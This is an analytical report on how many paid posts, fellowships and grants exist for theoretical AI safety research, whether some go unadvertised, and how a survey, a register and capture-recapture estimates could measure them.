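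MATS's autumn 2026 programme lasted ten weeks and offered fellows $5,000 a month plus housing, meals, travel and money for computing. MATS also began running three cohorts a year instead of two. After the programme, fellows can apply for an extension of six to twelve months. In recent cohorts about 80 per cent of applicants received one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. For a theorist the extension may be worth more than the original place, because proofs and definitions usually take longer than ten weeks.

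Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, ran the most clearly narrow programme. With money from ARIA, it sought roughly four to six people for ten weeks at £30 an hour, or £12,000 for full-time work. Applicants could be anything from keen undergraduates to postdocs but had to live in the UK. After two interviews, Dovetail paid candidates £200 to write a research proposal.

As in Altair's earlier fellowship, fellows need about six weeks to learn the background, which leaves four for research. Dovetail therefore asked for a write-up and did not expect big results. Even if all the fellows worked full time, the programme funded about one year of work in total, of which about 60 per cent would go on learning the background.

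The PIBBSS fellowship pairs researchers in subjects such as neuroscience, economics and evolutionary biology with safety mentors for three months. In summer 2026 PrincInt paid fellows $4,000 a month plus support with housing in London. A first winter cohort, in Cape Town, was due to run from November 2026 to February 2027. Some fellows do theory, but the fellowship selects people for their background in a relevant discipline, so none of the three counts can include all its places.

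The six-week residency that PIBBSS and Iliad ran in early 2026 paid more per week because it was for established researchers. PIBBSS set the stipend at $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority, and let exceptional applicants take part remotely so they could keep their academic posts. Iliad has since replaced the residency with a fellowship and "intensives". Shorter events include AFFINE's first seminar, a retreat where participants tutored one another on the fundamental difficulties of alignment.

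| Programme | Length | Pay per full-time week | Places | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS theory track, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | About $1,150, plus housing and meals | – | One stream narrow, others middle, wide or outside |
| PIBBSS fellowship, summer 2026 | 3 months | About $920, plus housing support | – | Depends on the project |
| Dovetail fellowship, 2026 | 10 weeks | £1,200 | 4–6 | Narrow |
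| PIBBSS and Iliad residency, 2026 | 6 weeks | $1,000–2,500 | – | Depends on the project |

Later careers are harder to compare. MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure covers every track. MATS warns that its alumni survey was voluntary and that successful alumni were more likely to respond. If the 75 per cent comes from that survey, the true figure may be lower. PIBBSS lists Anthropic, AISI, Oxford, Harvard and Google among its fellows' destinations, but doesn't give proportions. Neither record shows how many people who trained in theory are still doing it two years later.

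A doctorate gives a newcomer far more time. The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety pays students who have a place on a doctoral programme and their supervisor's confirmation that they may work on AI existential safety. Applicants must submit a technical specification of their research, and fellows submit a progress report of about one page each year. These conditions are light for several years of funding, but students must first find a willing supervisor and know roughly what they will research.

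### The shortage of mentors

Kidd told the podcast host Jacob Haimes that MATS still considers mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. Yet 275 people applied to be mentors in summer 2026, and Kidd said MATS rejected about 80 per cent of them. That would leave about 55 mentors, but MATS advertised 100 for the same programme, so the percentage may be imprecise or some applications may have brought in more than one mentor.

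Kidd also said that at least 100, and perhaps 150, of the rejected mentors were good enough, and that he passes their names to other training programmes. So the programmes cannot use all the experienced people who are willing to supervise. Yet in the late-2025 interviews, employers complained about a lack of senior supervisors. The two accounts are consistent only if most of these mentors can spare a few hours a week but cannot run a team. In Demski's stream, for example, each fellow gets an hour alone with Demski every week and a two-hour group meeting. A volunteer could manage that alongside a job, but an employee would need much more supervision.

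It is unclear how much of this spare capacity is in theoretical research. In the winter 2024–25 round, MATS received mentor applications from 18 people in oversight and control, 14 in evaluations and 24 in interpretability. Based on the percentages MATS gives, about 30 more applied in governance and agency combined, so agency probably had far fewer than 30.

A MATS staff member wrote in 2025 that a growing number of mentors care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, usually in machine learning. The share of fellows with a strong Connector disposition seemed to have fallen, although their number had generally risen as the programme grew. One applicant with no technical background had a very hard time finding a mentor who would make room for "just thinking about intelligence".

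One mentor, however, replied that he had chosen his latest fellows for their willingness to spend the programme thinking, without feeling pressure to produce anything. He had spent an internship that way in 2017 and thought it had helped him. But he acknowledged that fellows' careers benefit most from projects whose results other people can easily judge, so a fellow may not want this freedom even if a mentor offers it.

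### What Refine tried

Refine was the most direct attempt to train people for open-ended theoretical work. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture in 2022 as a three-month, fully paid fellowship in London. Shimi argued in the announcement that no existing programme was dedicated to helping independent researchers build original agendas. He explained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that newcomers who start alone get hardly any feedback, because most feedback comes from other researchers and newcomers usually don't know any.

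Shimi set Refine's participants the demanding goal of developing agendas radically different from the established ones, as Christiano, Kosoy, Wentworth and Byrnes had done. He judged that none of the five participants had met it by the end of the first cohort. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were close to existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and one wanted more training before working on alignment.

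By other measures the programme went well. The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and in an exit survey all five said they would highly recommend Refine. Conjecture reported that Shimi blamed the failure partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways and he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas and tolerate the difficulties of independent research, and should have taught them more about the alignment problem at the start.

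The LessWrong commenter who imagined 10,000 interpretability researchers and 10 in agent foundations considered Refine more of a success than Shimi did. The commenter expected very few people to find a genuinely new direction even if the organisers did everything right, and thought the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach, which two of the five participants had achieved. Benson-Tilsen proposed instead to test whether established alignment thinkers judged the participants to be well on the way to new directions. Benson-Tilsen and the commenter both thought three months was far too short.

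Five people are also too few to show much. If each participant had a 10 per cent chance of finding a radically new agenda, 59 per cent of five-person cohorts would produce none. Even with a 20 per cent chance, a third would produce none. The result counts against very high hopes for a three-month programme, but it is compatible with a success rate that many funders would gladly pay for.

Shimi also decided against a second cohort because he no longer believed in the goal of training people to find new directions. That goal leaves the hard question of what alignment requires for someone else to answer later. He thought he had a promising way to study that question himself, and that he was worse at field-building than most people who did it. Part of Refine's purpose was to reach people with very different backgrounds, which he thought MATS was unlikely to do but hoped PIBBSS might. By then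 PIBBSS had some evidence from its 2022 cohort that it could attract strong candidates from other fields, though it also needed to improve its outreach to conceptual social scientists.

### Does the shortage keep itself going?

Benson-Tilsen offered an explanation of why so few people attempt this kind of work, but said that its assumptions could be false. In this account, funders rely mostly on recommendations from people they trust, and that trust comes from thousands of small interactions across the community. Those interactions also give funders a sense of what is important, which they apply without noticing, and paying a bright newcomer to think for three years without a plan seems unimportant to them. Newcomers see neither money nor encouragement for such work, so they mostly do not try. As a result, there really are few good candidates waiting for funding, and a funder who looks for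 them will conclude that nothing is missing.

Each step predicts something different.

| Step | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Funders rely on diffuse trust | Of two applicants with similar plans, the one whom trusted people know does much better |
| They silently class open-ended work as unimportant | Such proposals fail although nobody raises a specific objection |
| Newcomers therefore do not try | Few apply, and many more would if a funder publicly promised to pay |
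| So few fundable candidates appear | A new fund finds few at first and more after some years, as people prepare for it |

The first step has the best support. Kidd told Haimes that MATS had built its committee for choosing mentors from experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted, or would consult, about grants. He calls the process a chain of trust, in which the committee helps choose the mentors and the mentors choose the fellows. He also said that MATS alumni succeed partly because leading researchers will give them references. In MATS's own analysis, references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other type of reference.

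But trust may be informative. In the same analysis, these references also slightly predicted mentors' later ratings, though mostly because they overlapped with other signs of ability. Kidd denied that the committee simply reproduces the funder's preferences. He said MATS deliberately adds mentors with marginal agendas, and that these long shots can together make up a substantial part of the programme.

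The second step is harder to test because unstated judgments leave no record, but some of the judgments are public. When Open Philanthropy set a high bar for research on agency, it explained that the topic had attracted more interest than its tractability justified. Kidd told Haimes that the people running laboratories say they have plenty of ideas and need people to carry them out. Funders and employers may undervalue open-ended theory, but they do so at least partly for stated reasons. The problem is therefore easier to address than Benson-Tilsen suggested, because people can dispute those reasons.

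The 687 people who ticked theory at MATS count against a strong version of the third step, since many newcomers do come forward when a programme offers theory. But applying for ten supervised weeks is very different from asking for three years without a plan. In a comment on one of Wentworth's essays, a physics doctoral student who had followed the field for years said they would happily have worked for little money under someone with grand theoretical ambitions. The only route they could see was applying to MATS, which they thought would probably lead to research on easier problems. There may be many such people, and application counts would miss those who gave up before applying.

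Nobody has properly tested the last step. To test it, a fund would have to announce that it would pay for open-ended work for several years, then see whether better candidates appeared. If this kind of ability is rare, good candidates would remain few however long the fund ran. Refine had one cohort and recruited from the existing community, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

Kidd replied mainly that money would not be enough. Even if he had much more to give away on Manifund, he was not sure that no-questions-asked stipends of one to three years would help people who lacked mentors, useful feedback, colleagues and, where necessary, access to the most advanced models. He also asked why MIRI did not pay and mentor such people itself. Benson-Tilsen, who did not speak for MIRI, thought MIRI saw almost no existing research as promising. Kidd told Haimes that when others call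 for radically new ideas, he asks, "how will you know it when you see it?"

This is a serious objection to unsupervised grants, and it fits Shimi's view that newcomers who start alone get too little feedback. It is a weaker objection to Benson-Tilsen's explanation, which could be right about the cause even if money alone would not fix the problem. A shortage of mentors may be part of the same cycle, since few people can supervise open-ended theory now if few could afford to do it ten years ago.

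Kidd's other reply was that exploratory doctorates already provide what Benson-Tilsen wanted. He quoted the view that a PhD is long enough to try two or more risky agendas. Funding that follows the student would protect some of the freedom to do this, and the student could work in one of the safety offices in Berkeley, Boston or London.

Benson-Tilsen had already doubted that many professors on a list of potential supervisors would support real exploration. More broadly, he objected that no academic community can yet judge progress on the core problems of alignment, so a student would have to ignore the opinions of nearly everyone nearby, including the person who funds and advises them. He also objected to the technical specification that the Buterin fellowship requires, because a funder looking for new foundations wants work that nobody can specify yet. He suggested that funders tell students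 explicitly that the purpose is to find new approaches and that they will not be judged on academic success.

The commenter who had defended Refine went through the same list of potential supervisors and would have recommended three or four, provided they agreed in advance that the student need not publish. About ten more were possible but probably not good choices. This estimate is slightly more hopeful than Benson-Tilsen's guess of one and a half among the dozen he knew, but neither figure comes from asking the professors. The commenter found it easier to imagine a mathematics department being useful than a machine learning department, and thought a PhD could make sense for a student who needs stable funding but was a strange choice for a funder of work on new foundations.

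In a later discussion, Benson-Tilsen argued that MATS discourages this kind of research. He thought a physicist with $30,000 a year could begin thinking about alignment from scratch, whereas a MATS fellow soon has to worry about extensions, grant applications and which organisation to join. A commenter who valued MATS's mentoring disagreed about the programme, but agreed that some fellows should have one or two years of unconditional funding. They still disagreed about whether a newcomer should first spend a few months among other safety researchers.

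### Why researchers may drift towards easier problems

Benson-Tilsen explains why few people start, and Wentworth, in a post-mortem of the alignment field, explains why those who do may stop. Wentworth describes two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends several months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its sensors could mislead people. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

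In this story, the field gradually fills with people like Bob even if nobody is dishonest or foolish, because progress on *something* is easy to measure and its effect on humanity's chances is not. Wentworth notes that this would happen whether or not the easy problems were the right ones, so the model alone cannot show that the field has its priorities wrong.

Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, in which a third newcomer, Carol, notices the central difficulty of Alice's problem, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier within seconds. She then finds a reason for switching, and if someone refutes it, she finds another. Wentworth thinks the remedy is to recruit people who can see a way to begin. In his experience that takes roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, while the field has mostly recruited ordinary science undergraduates through effective-altruist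 student clubs. He would also like the new recruits to form a community largely separate from the present one.

Wentworth's account of recruitment is the easiest part to check, and it seems to be wrong about MATS at least. A commenter with access to MATS's figures replied that only about 20 per cent of its scholars in the previous four programmes had been undergraduates. In the latest round, student groups ranked sixth among the sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. Another commenter asked whether anyone had tested what happens when physics postdocs try the core problems. Wentworth's evidence was his impression of people he had met, especially at a conference on alignment theory, where the attendees were self-selected.

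Others rejected Wentworth's judgment of the easier work. One compared him to the language researchers who insisted that neural networks learned only the surface of language and would never lead to real understanding. The point was that work that seems superficial can turn out to be the first step. Wentworth agreed that much of the work in any field is poor, but objected that in alignment the poor work attracts the most imitators. He exempted interpretability from this criticism, and said it might plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as it appears to have.

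A more fundamental reply was that theorists drift too. They disagree about which problems are hard, so most of them must be wrong about something, and with few experiments to correct them they can spend years on a mistaken approach. One commenter thought this had done about as much harm as the search for easy problems. Another called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" that assumed unlimited computing power and a sharp boundary between an agent and the world. Defenders answered that mathematicians and computer scientists routinely study infinite cases first, and that agent foundations researchers had tried hardest to drop the assumption of a sharp boundary.

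These replies weaken Wentworth's judgement of the field more than his account of who leaves it. Several people recognised the pressure he described. One had attempted the hard version of the problem for months at a time, alone and without funding, and burned out each time. Another had recently stopped pursuing publications, and would have done so sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress.

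If the selection model is right, more short fellowships might not produce many more theorists. A ten-week programme that ends with a write-up favours Bob over Alice, even if its organisers, like Dovetail's, say that big results take longer. The model also predicts that people who train in theory will leave it faster than experimenters leave experimental work, and that the gap will be smaller among those with secure long-term funding. But if many theorists did leave, we would still not know whether they had lost their funding, lost confidence or correctly concluded that their approach had failed.

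### Are mathematicians moving into safety theory?

AI's results in mathematics in 2026, such as the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, might increase the number of people seeking work in theoretical AI safety more than any fellowship could, if they lead mathematicians to leave academic research. But those who leave could instead go into finance, software or an AI company's research team, most of which have far more jobs than safety theory. Some will also wonder whether AI threatens a career in safety theory just as much as one in academic mathematics.

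MATS's applicant numbers cannot settle the question. Completed applications rose from 1,296 in one round to 2,210 in the next, for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. But the figures cover all tracks, and MATS had finished selecting by May. The apparent drop in the share of applicants with doctorates, from 28 to 8 per cent, may mean that fewer trained researchers applied, or it may come from how MATS recorded the answers, since the education categories for summer 2026 add up to only 75 per cent. Applications for the winter 2027 programme closed on 6 September 2026, so any later results in mathematics could affect MATS's figures only from the following round.

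## Missing, or only unadvertised

People looking for theoretical work leave a record when they apply, but an employer who quietly hires a former colleague may leave none. A list of announced posts and grants could therefore miss part of the market, perhaps a large part. An opportunity can be in any of four states.

| State | What exists before anyone is chosen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A public call | Dovetail's 2026 fellowship |
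| Filled privately | A role and a budget that only the employer and a few others know about | Probably some of the five places on Resolution's agent foundations team |
| Created on request | Money that its holder might spend this way if the right person asked | Ryan Kidd's offer to consider paying for a revival of Refine |
| Absent | At most a wish | Vanessa Kosoy's third researcher, whose salary nobody provided |

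People who say "there are no jobs" and people who say "there are jobs you cannot see" can agree on the number of announced posts, because anyone can count them. They can also agree that many posts theorists would like do not exist. They disagree only about how many posts are in the two middle states.

Privately filled posts aren't advertised, but the person hired has a contract and a start date, so anyone can find the hire afterwards by comparing new staff with old advertisements. Posts created on request are harder to find because they don't exist until somebody asks, and the employer may not know beforehand whether it would create one. The decision also depends on who asks and how much money is left that month.

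We also can't count such posts by adding up what employers say they would do. If 20 organisations would each make room for one outstanding theorist, but only three people are good enough, at most three of the 20 posts can exist. Adding up offers can also count the same money twice. Kidd offered to consider funding both exploratory doctorates and a new Refine from one regranting budget, so paying for one would have left less for the other.

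Even after a hire, an outsider can't easily tell whether a post was filled privately or created on request. For example, the appointments of Resolution's five theorists would look the same whether Resolution set aside money for a team and then chose them, or made room for a team they had proposed.

### The exception for experienced researchers

The best evidence that some organisations would create posts on request comes from the 2024 interviews. In them, yams and colleagues found that few organisations were interested in hiring Connectors, but most would make an exception if an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas asked to join.

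The finding has limits as evidence about theorists. It concerns Connectors, most of whom run experiments, so an employer who would make room for Paul Christiano might not do the same for someone who only proves theorems. The interviewees also didn't have to act on what they said. The interviewers heard, too, that some highly respected Connectors would fit badly at a particular organisation, because its leaders' view of their ideas would limit what they could contribute. "Most organisations would make an exception" may therefore mean that each would make one for a few people whose ideas its leaders already like. Few employers are likely to feel that way about a theory of agency.

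Abram Demski's first weeks of looking for work after leaving MIRI were a small test of the exception. Demski was one of the people it should have fitted best and got no immediate offer, but may never have approached the organisations that MATS interviewed.

If an opportunity is something a person could obtain, a post open only to someone with a strong record is not an opportunity for a newcomer. Asking for the post does not help, because the newcomer still lacks the required record. Similarly, a hospital that would always find room for a famous surgeon may have no places for medical students.

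Such posts can still matter to a newcomer's decision, because a career in theory might lead to one. How much they matter depends on the newcomer's chance of acquiring the record and on who pays in the meantime. yams and colleagues write that inexperienced Connectors tend not to contribute much, and that they mature by regularly debating people in the field, who are short of time and often work in communities that are hard to enter. The most widely accepted way to identify a good Connector was for several experts to talk with the person, usually over weeks. Suppose one newcomer in five would earn a sufficient record after three years of support. A newcomer with that support would then have a one-in-five chance of a senior post through the exception, while a newcomer without it would have almost no chance.

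Creating places on request may still help newcomers indirectly. In the exchange about the footnote, Kidd invited experienced agent foundations researchers who wanted to mentor to contact MATS, and said that this subfield seemed particularly short of good mentors. Those mentoring places were created on request and open only to senior people, but each mentor who takes one makes room for several fellows, whose places MATS announces publicly. Demski's 2026 stream offered fellows' places of this kind.

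### Reasons to think much is hidden

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 hire mainly on trusted references. Such employers gain little from advertising a job, since advertisements mostly attract strangers. MATS Research adds that this is why fellowships serve as hiring pipelines, because they let an employer watch someone work for months. A public call for fellows can therefore lead to a job that is never advertised, and a count of advertisements would include the fellowship but not the job.

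Grants that begin with a private recommendation work similarly, except that the funder may contact the candidate first, so the candidate doesn't have to ask for funding.

Founders are a third source. When someone starts an organisation to pursue an idea, the obvious first employees are people who have already worked on it with them. Resolution, for example, began with colleagues from its founders' previous employers.

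The gap between Stephen McAleese's 9 full-time narrow posts and the 28 people Arb Research names offers some support for this view, because some of the others may have arrangements that nobody advertised. But some may be unpaid, which would be evidence that posts are missing.

### Reasons to think little is

An organisation with one to five staff has few posts that could go unadvertised. McAleese's narrow count has four rows, two of which each cover a single person. If all four employers privately hired one more person every year, there would be four unadvertised posts a year. That would be fast growth for such a small group of employers, but still few posts by any ordinary standard.

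These employers are also unlikely to create many posts for people who ask. Small organisations are usually short of money, so a founder may welcome a theorist who writes in but be unable to pay. The small groups do advertise. Alex Altair publicly sought a collaborator for 20 hours a week, and Kosoy publicly sought funding for a salary before having anyone to receive it. People who publicise openings this small or uncertain probably don't keep many better ones secret.

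This argument applies only to the specialist employers. A university department, a government institute or a company could employ a theorist among hundreds of other staff, and few outsiders would notice. The argument also applies poorly to grants, because a private donor can support a theorist without having any staff.

MATS asked for counterexamples, but nobody in the LessWrong discussion named a vacancy or grant that it had missed. Kidd himself suggested the specific funding sources that came up, mainly the Vitalik Buterin fellowship and his own regranting budget. Nobody commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy named a theory job either.

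The silence is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because few people may have noticed the request. Kidd made it in a comment, and the report's footnote states the claim without asking for counterexamples, so someone who read only the report would not have seen the request. A founder about to hire a friend also had no reason to reply. Suppose ten people knew of a suitable hidden post, and each had a 10 per cent chance of both seeing the request and answering. The chance that nobody answered would be 35 per cent. If there were no such posts, silence would be certain. On these invented figures, the silence roughly triples the odds that there are no hidden posts rather than a few. People may also have replied to MATS privately, although the 2025 follow-up mentions none.

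Dovetail's 2026 fellowship, a few questions in the Alignment Project's 2025 call and Resolution's agent foundations team are real opportunities within the narrow count. But all of them were announced at least a year after Kidd's request, so they show that the market changed, not that MATS had overlooked something in 2024. Dovetail and the Alignment Project invited applications, while Resolution announced its team after filling it.

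### What labour economists and sociologists have measured

Studies of ordinary jobs give some idea of how large the hidden part of a market can be. In the classic study, the sociologist Mark Granovetter looked at 282 men in professional, technical and managerial jobs in a Boston suburb, all of whom had recently changed jobs. He interviewed a random 100 in person and surveyed the rest by post. About 56 per cent had found their new job through personal contacts.

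*The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) reports that information about jobs usually passed through few people, although Granovetter had expected long chains. Among 64 men whose information he traced, 39 per cent had heard directly from the employer, whom they already knew, 45 per cent through one intermediary, and 16 per cent through two or more. The contacts were mostly not close friends. Of 54 men who had used a contact, 17 per cent had been seeing that person at least twice a week, 56 per cent less often but more than once a year, and 28 per cent once a year or less. Many contacts were old college friends or former workmates.

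Granovetter (2018), in *Getting a Job*, a reissue of his book from the 1970s, reports that over 80 per cent of the contacts who passed on news of a job also put in a good word. The few men who heard through longer chains seldom got this help. These men tended to be young and at risk of unemployment, and Granovetter thought they resembled people who relied on advertisements and agencies. A newcomer to AI safety who hears third-hand about a theory post is in much the same position.

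More recent rates are also high. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Job Hunting Reach Out and Touch Somebody*, the management professor Matthew Bidwell says that around half of the jobs Wharton's MBA alumni moved to after graduation came through personal contacts. But this figure and Granovetter's both measure how the successful candidate heard of the job, which the employer may also have advertised. Granovetter's result therefore doesn't depend on how a vacancy is defined, and neither figure shows how many jobs were unadvertised.

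Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, studied hiring from the employer's side. They analysed some 577,000 monthly reports, dated December 2000 to December 2006, from a US government survey that samples about 16,000 workplaces a month. A workplace reports a vacancy if, on the last business day of the month, a specific position exists, work could start within 30 days and the employer is actively looking for someone from outside. Active looking includes networking and word of mouth as well as advertising.

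Davis and colleagues found that 41.6 per cent of hires took place at workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. It would be easy to conclude that two jobs in five are hidden, but many of these posts simply opened and closed between two counts. To estimate how many, they modelled hiring day by day:

hires today = f × posts open yesterday

posts open today = (1 − f)(1 − d) × posts open yesterday + new posts

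Here f is the share of open posts that employers fill each day, and d is the much smaller share that lapse unfilled. Davis and colleagues added up these daily changes over a month of 26 working days and chose the values that matched the survey. On average f was about 5 per cent, so a typical vacancy lasted 20 working days. If we ignore lapses, a post that opens at the start of the month has a 74 per cent chance of being filled before the next count.

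Such quick hires explained 25 to 27 of the 41.6 percentage points, depending on how Davis and colleagues grouped the employers, which leaves 14 to 16 per cent of all hires unexplained. An earlier version of the paper, also called *The Establishment Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, put hires made without a vacancy at more than one in six. Davis and colleagues cite a separate analysis of a 1982 survey, in which 20 per cent of new hires involved no formal vacancy and no time spent recruiting.

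These remaining hires are the nearest national equivalent to posts created on request. In lecture slides, Davis (2010) listed "opportunistic and passive hiring behavior" among the possible explanations, which includes an employer who meets an attractive candidate and creates a post for them. But he also listed errors by respondents, temporary workers who became employees, and the 30-day rule, so the share of posts created for a particular person could be well below 14 per cent.

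Privately filled posts mostly do not show up in these figures. The survey counts a job as a vacancy even if the employer tells only three friends about it. The 41.6 per cent therefore includes jobs that employers advertised widely and leaves out some that they never advertised, so it is neither a maximum nor a minimum for the hidden share.

### Why these rates may not apply to a few dozen people

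The studies measure shares of hires, so they cannot show whether there were many hires or few. If a field fills five posts a year and 40 per cent of them are not advertised, an outsider misses two posts. A large unadvertised share is therefore compatible with MATS's claim that there are few opportunities.

Five hires a year are also too few for the share to be stable from one year to the next. If each hire had a 20 per cent chance of involving no vacancy, about a third of years would have no such hires and about a quarter would have two or more. Someone who looked at a single year could conclude that none of the market was hidden or that nearly half of it was.

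Theory posts also usually open and close slowly, whereas much of the 41.6 per cent comes from posts that employers fill within weeks. If a university advertises a postdoctoral position in January for a September start, the position would not count as a vacancy until August under the survey's 30-day rule, although anyone could have seen the advertisement for months. The survey excludes grants and positions meant for outside contractors, so it would miss many of the ways theorists earn a living.

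Small employers also often have no vacancies. When Davis and colleagues counted every workplace equally, 88 per cent had no vacancy at the end of an average month. We should therefore expect a three-person theory group to have an empty careers page whether or not it hires privately.

Hires in theoretical AI safety would probably involve personal ties even more often than in the suburb Granovetter studied, but those ties would be weaker evidence that jobs go unadvertised. According to Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job*, the most helpful contacts were moderately weak ones, who shared about ten acquaintances with the job seeker. Among some thirty people who attend the same meetings, almost any two may share that many. A theorist hired through a fully public competition would then still know the employer, while a newcomer might know nobody.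 The high rate of hiring through contacts would reflect the field's small size more than secrecy.

### Observations that would separate the two views

The two views imply different things about who gets hired, what happens to people who send unsolicited inquiries, and who applies when a theory job is advertised.

| Observation | If much is hidden | If little is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New theorists' earlier ties to the employer or funder | Most had worked together, and no public call came before the hire | Hires are few, and most followed a public call, whether or not the two had ties |
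| Unsolicited applications | Some qualified people receive a post or grant that nobody had announced | Even people with strong records mostly hear that there is no money or no interest |
| Response to an announced theory post | Few applicants with strong records, because most already have places | Many such applicants, including some who are unpaid or working outside theory |

In a field this small, almost every hire will already know the employer, so earlier ties are informative only if it is also known whether an outsider could have applied for the post. Experimental safety work would make a good comparison. If its employers also hire mostly people they know but advertise first, and theory employers do not advertise, then theory has a hidden market that the rest of the field lacks.

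Results for unsolicited applications should be separated by experience. The 2024 interviews suggest that people with strong records would sometimes succeed and newcomers almost never would. If so, both sides would be partly right, because unadvertised jobs would exist but newcomers could almost never get them. Resolution, which invites unsolicited applications, could in principle report how many people wrote in and what happened to them.

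The total number of applicants for an announced post is weak evidence, because newcomers without connections will apply under either view. The number of *experienced* applicants is better evidence, but it is also easy to misread. If theorists have given up and left, as Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's explanation of the shortage implies, a first announcement may attract few of them even though almost no jobs were hidden. Repeated announcements would then attract more over several years, which a hidden market gives no particular reason to expect. Recent hiring can also lower the number. Resolution employed five experienced theorists in 2026, so another employer who advertises now may find fewer strong candidates than in 2024, when Demski was looking for work. That would look like evidence of many hidden jobs, but one new team could be the cause.

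## The data that would settle it

If a research team had four kinds of record covering the same twelve months, it could tell whether the market is hidden, empty, or short of candidates.

| Instrument | What it measures | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Register of posts | How many places open, for what research and for how long | Employers, job boards and training programmes, mostly in public |
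| Survey of recent hires and grantees | How many places had no public call | The people who got them |
| Funders' records | Who applies for theory money and who gets it | Funders, mostly in private |
| Survey of people who left theory or never applied | How many capable people have no place | Training programmes, for past applicants; nobody, for the rest |

Before collecting any data, the team should publish its definitions and the results it would accept as evidence for each verdict. Otherwise people would probably argue about what the new data meant, as they already do with the existing data.

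### A register of posts

The register would list every theoretical post, fellowship and training place that opens during the year, with its length, pay and required experience, and later record whether each was filled. McAleese and Arb Research have already listed most of the likely employers, and MATS has its own list, which Ryan Kidd shared for *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

Official definitions of a vacancy are too narrow for this purpose. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (Beręsewicz, Cherniaiev and Pater, 2021) gives the European definition as a paid post that is new, unoccupied or about to become vacant. The employer must be actively looking for someone from outside and intend to fill the post immediately or within a specific period. European vacancy statistics also exclude freelance contracts and traineeships. These rules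 would leave out Dovetail's fellowships and every personal grant, so a register of theory openings should list them too, but separately from jobs.

Old advertisements can make the market look busier than it is. Polish employment offices check for this by asking employers, usually every two weeks, whether a post is still open. Theoretical AI safety research has so few employers that one person could do the same every month. They could also ask how many people each advertisement is meant to recruit, since Resolution's call for research scientists gives no number.

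The register will also miss posts, and nobody can tell how many from it alone. Beręsewicz and colleagues cite studies in which a single website carried about 35 per cent of vacancies in the United States, 40 per cent in Britain and 95 per cent in Sweden.

Two people should independently code each post as narrow, middle, wide or none of these. Some posts are hard to classify. AISI's call on learning theory, for example, asks for a learning rate that would guarantee that training by debate reaches an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. One rater might code it as middle because it involves a safety guarantee, and another as wide because it involves learning rates.

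The usual measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* defines as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Po is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. In an invented example, two raters code 300 posts. Each puts 12 in the narrow count, and 8 posts are in both counts. The raters therefore agree on 292 of the 300 posts, or 97.3 per cent. Chance would produce 92.3 per cent agreement, so κ is only 0.65. If each had put half the posts in the narrow count, eight disagreements would give a κ of 0.95.

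According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, kappa tends to underestimate agreement on rare categories. In this example, though, the low kappa reflects real disagreement. Both raters accept 8 posts as narrow, and at least one accepts 16, so the narrow count could be anywhere from 8 to 16 depending on how the disputed posts are resolved. The team should publish that range as well as kappa.

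### A survey of people who recently found a place

The team would ask everyone who started a theoretical post or grant that year whether there was a public call, whether a stranger could have applied, who made first contact, and whether the post would have existed without them. It should ask separately how they heard about the opening, because employers often advertise a job and use contacts as well. In Poland in 2018, 64 per cent of companies advertised through public employment offices, 47 per cent used job boards and 41 per cent relied on staff recommendations, so many must have used more than one method.

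The team might as well survey everyone rather than a sample. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, calculate that estimating a percentage to within five points takes 384 replies from a large population, but only 218 from a population of 500. The same correction for population size gives about 52 replies for a population of 60.

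People may not know whether their job was advertised, so the team should check their answers against the register. It could also survey employers, but employers' answers can be badly incomplete. In mid-2018, Polish employers' survey answers implied that they had reported about 34,000 vacancies to employment offices, but the offices' database contained about 65,000. Small employers, which include most theory groups, are also harder to reach. About 94 per cent of Polish employers with at least 50 staff answered the survey, compared with about 35 per cent of those with nine or fewer.

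### Estimating the posts on neither list

Some posts will appear neither on public boards nor in the survey. Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch has marks. With two lists of posts, the formula is

N = n1 × n2 / m,

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of posts on each list, m is the number on both and N is the estimated total.

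In an invented example, public boards carry 30 posts that employers later fill. A survey of recent hires finds 24 posts, 12 of which were also on the boards. The survey therefore found 12 of the 30 advertised posts, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of all posts, the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60.

| Invented posts | Found by the survey | Not found by the survey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On public boards | 12 | 18 | 30 |
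| Not on public boards | 12 | 18 (estimated) | 30 (estimated) |
| Total | 24 | 36 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 42 different posts, so 18 are on neither. On this estimate, someone who relied on the boards would see only half the market.

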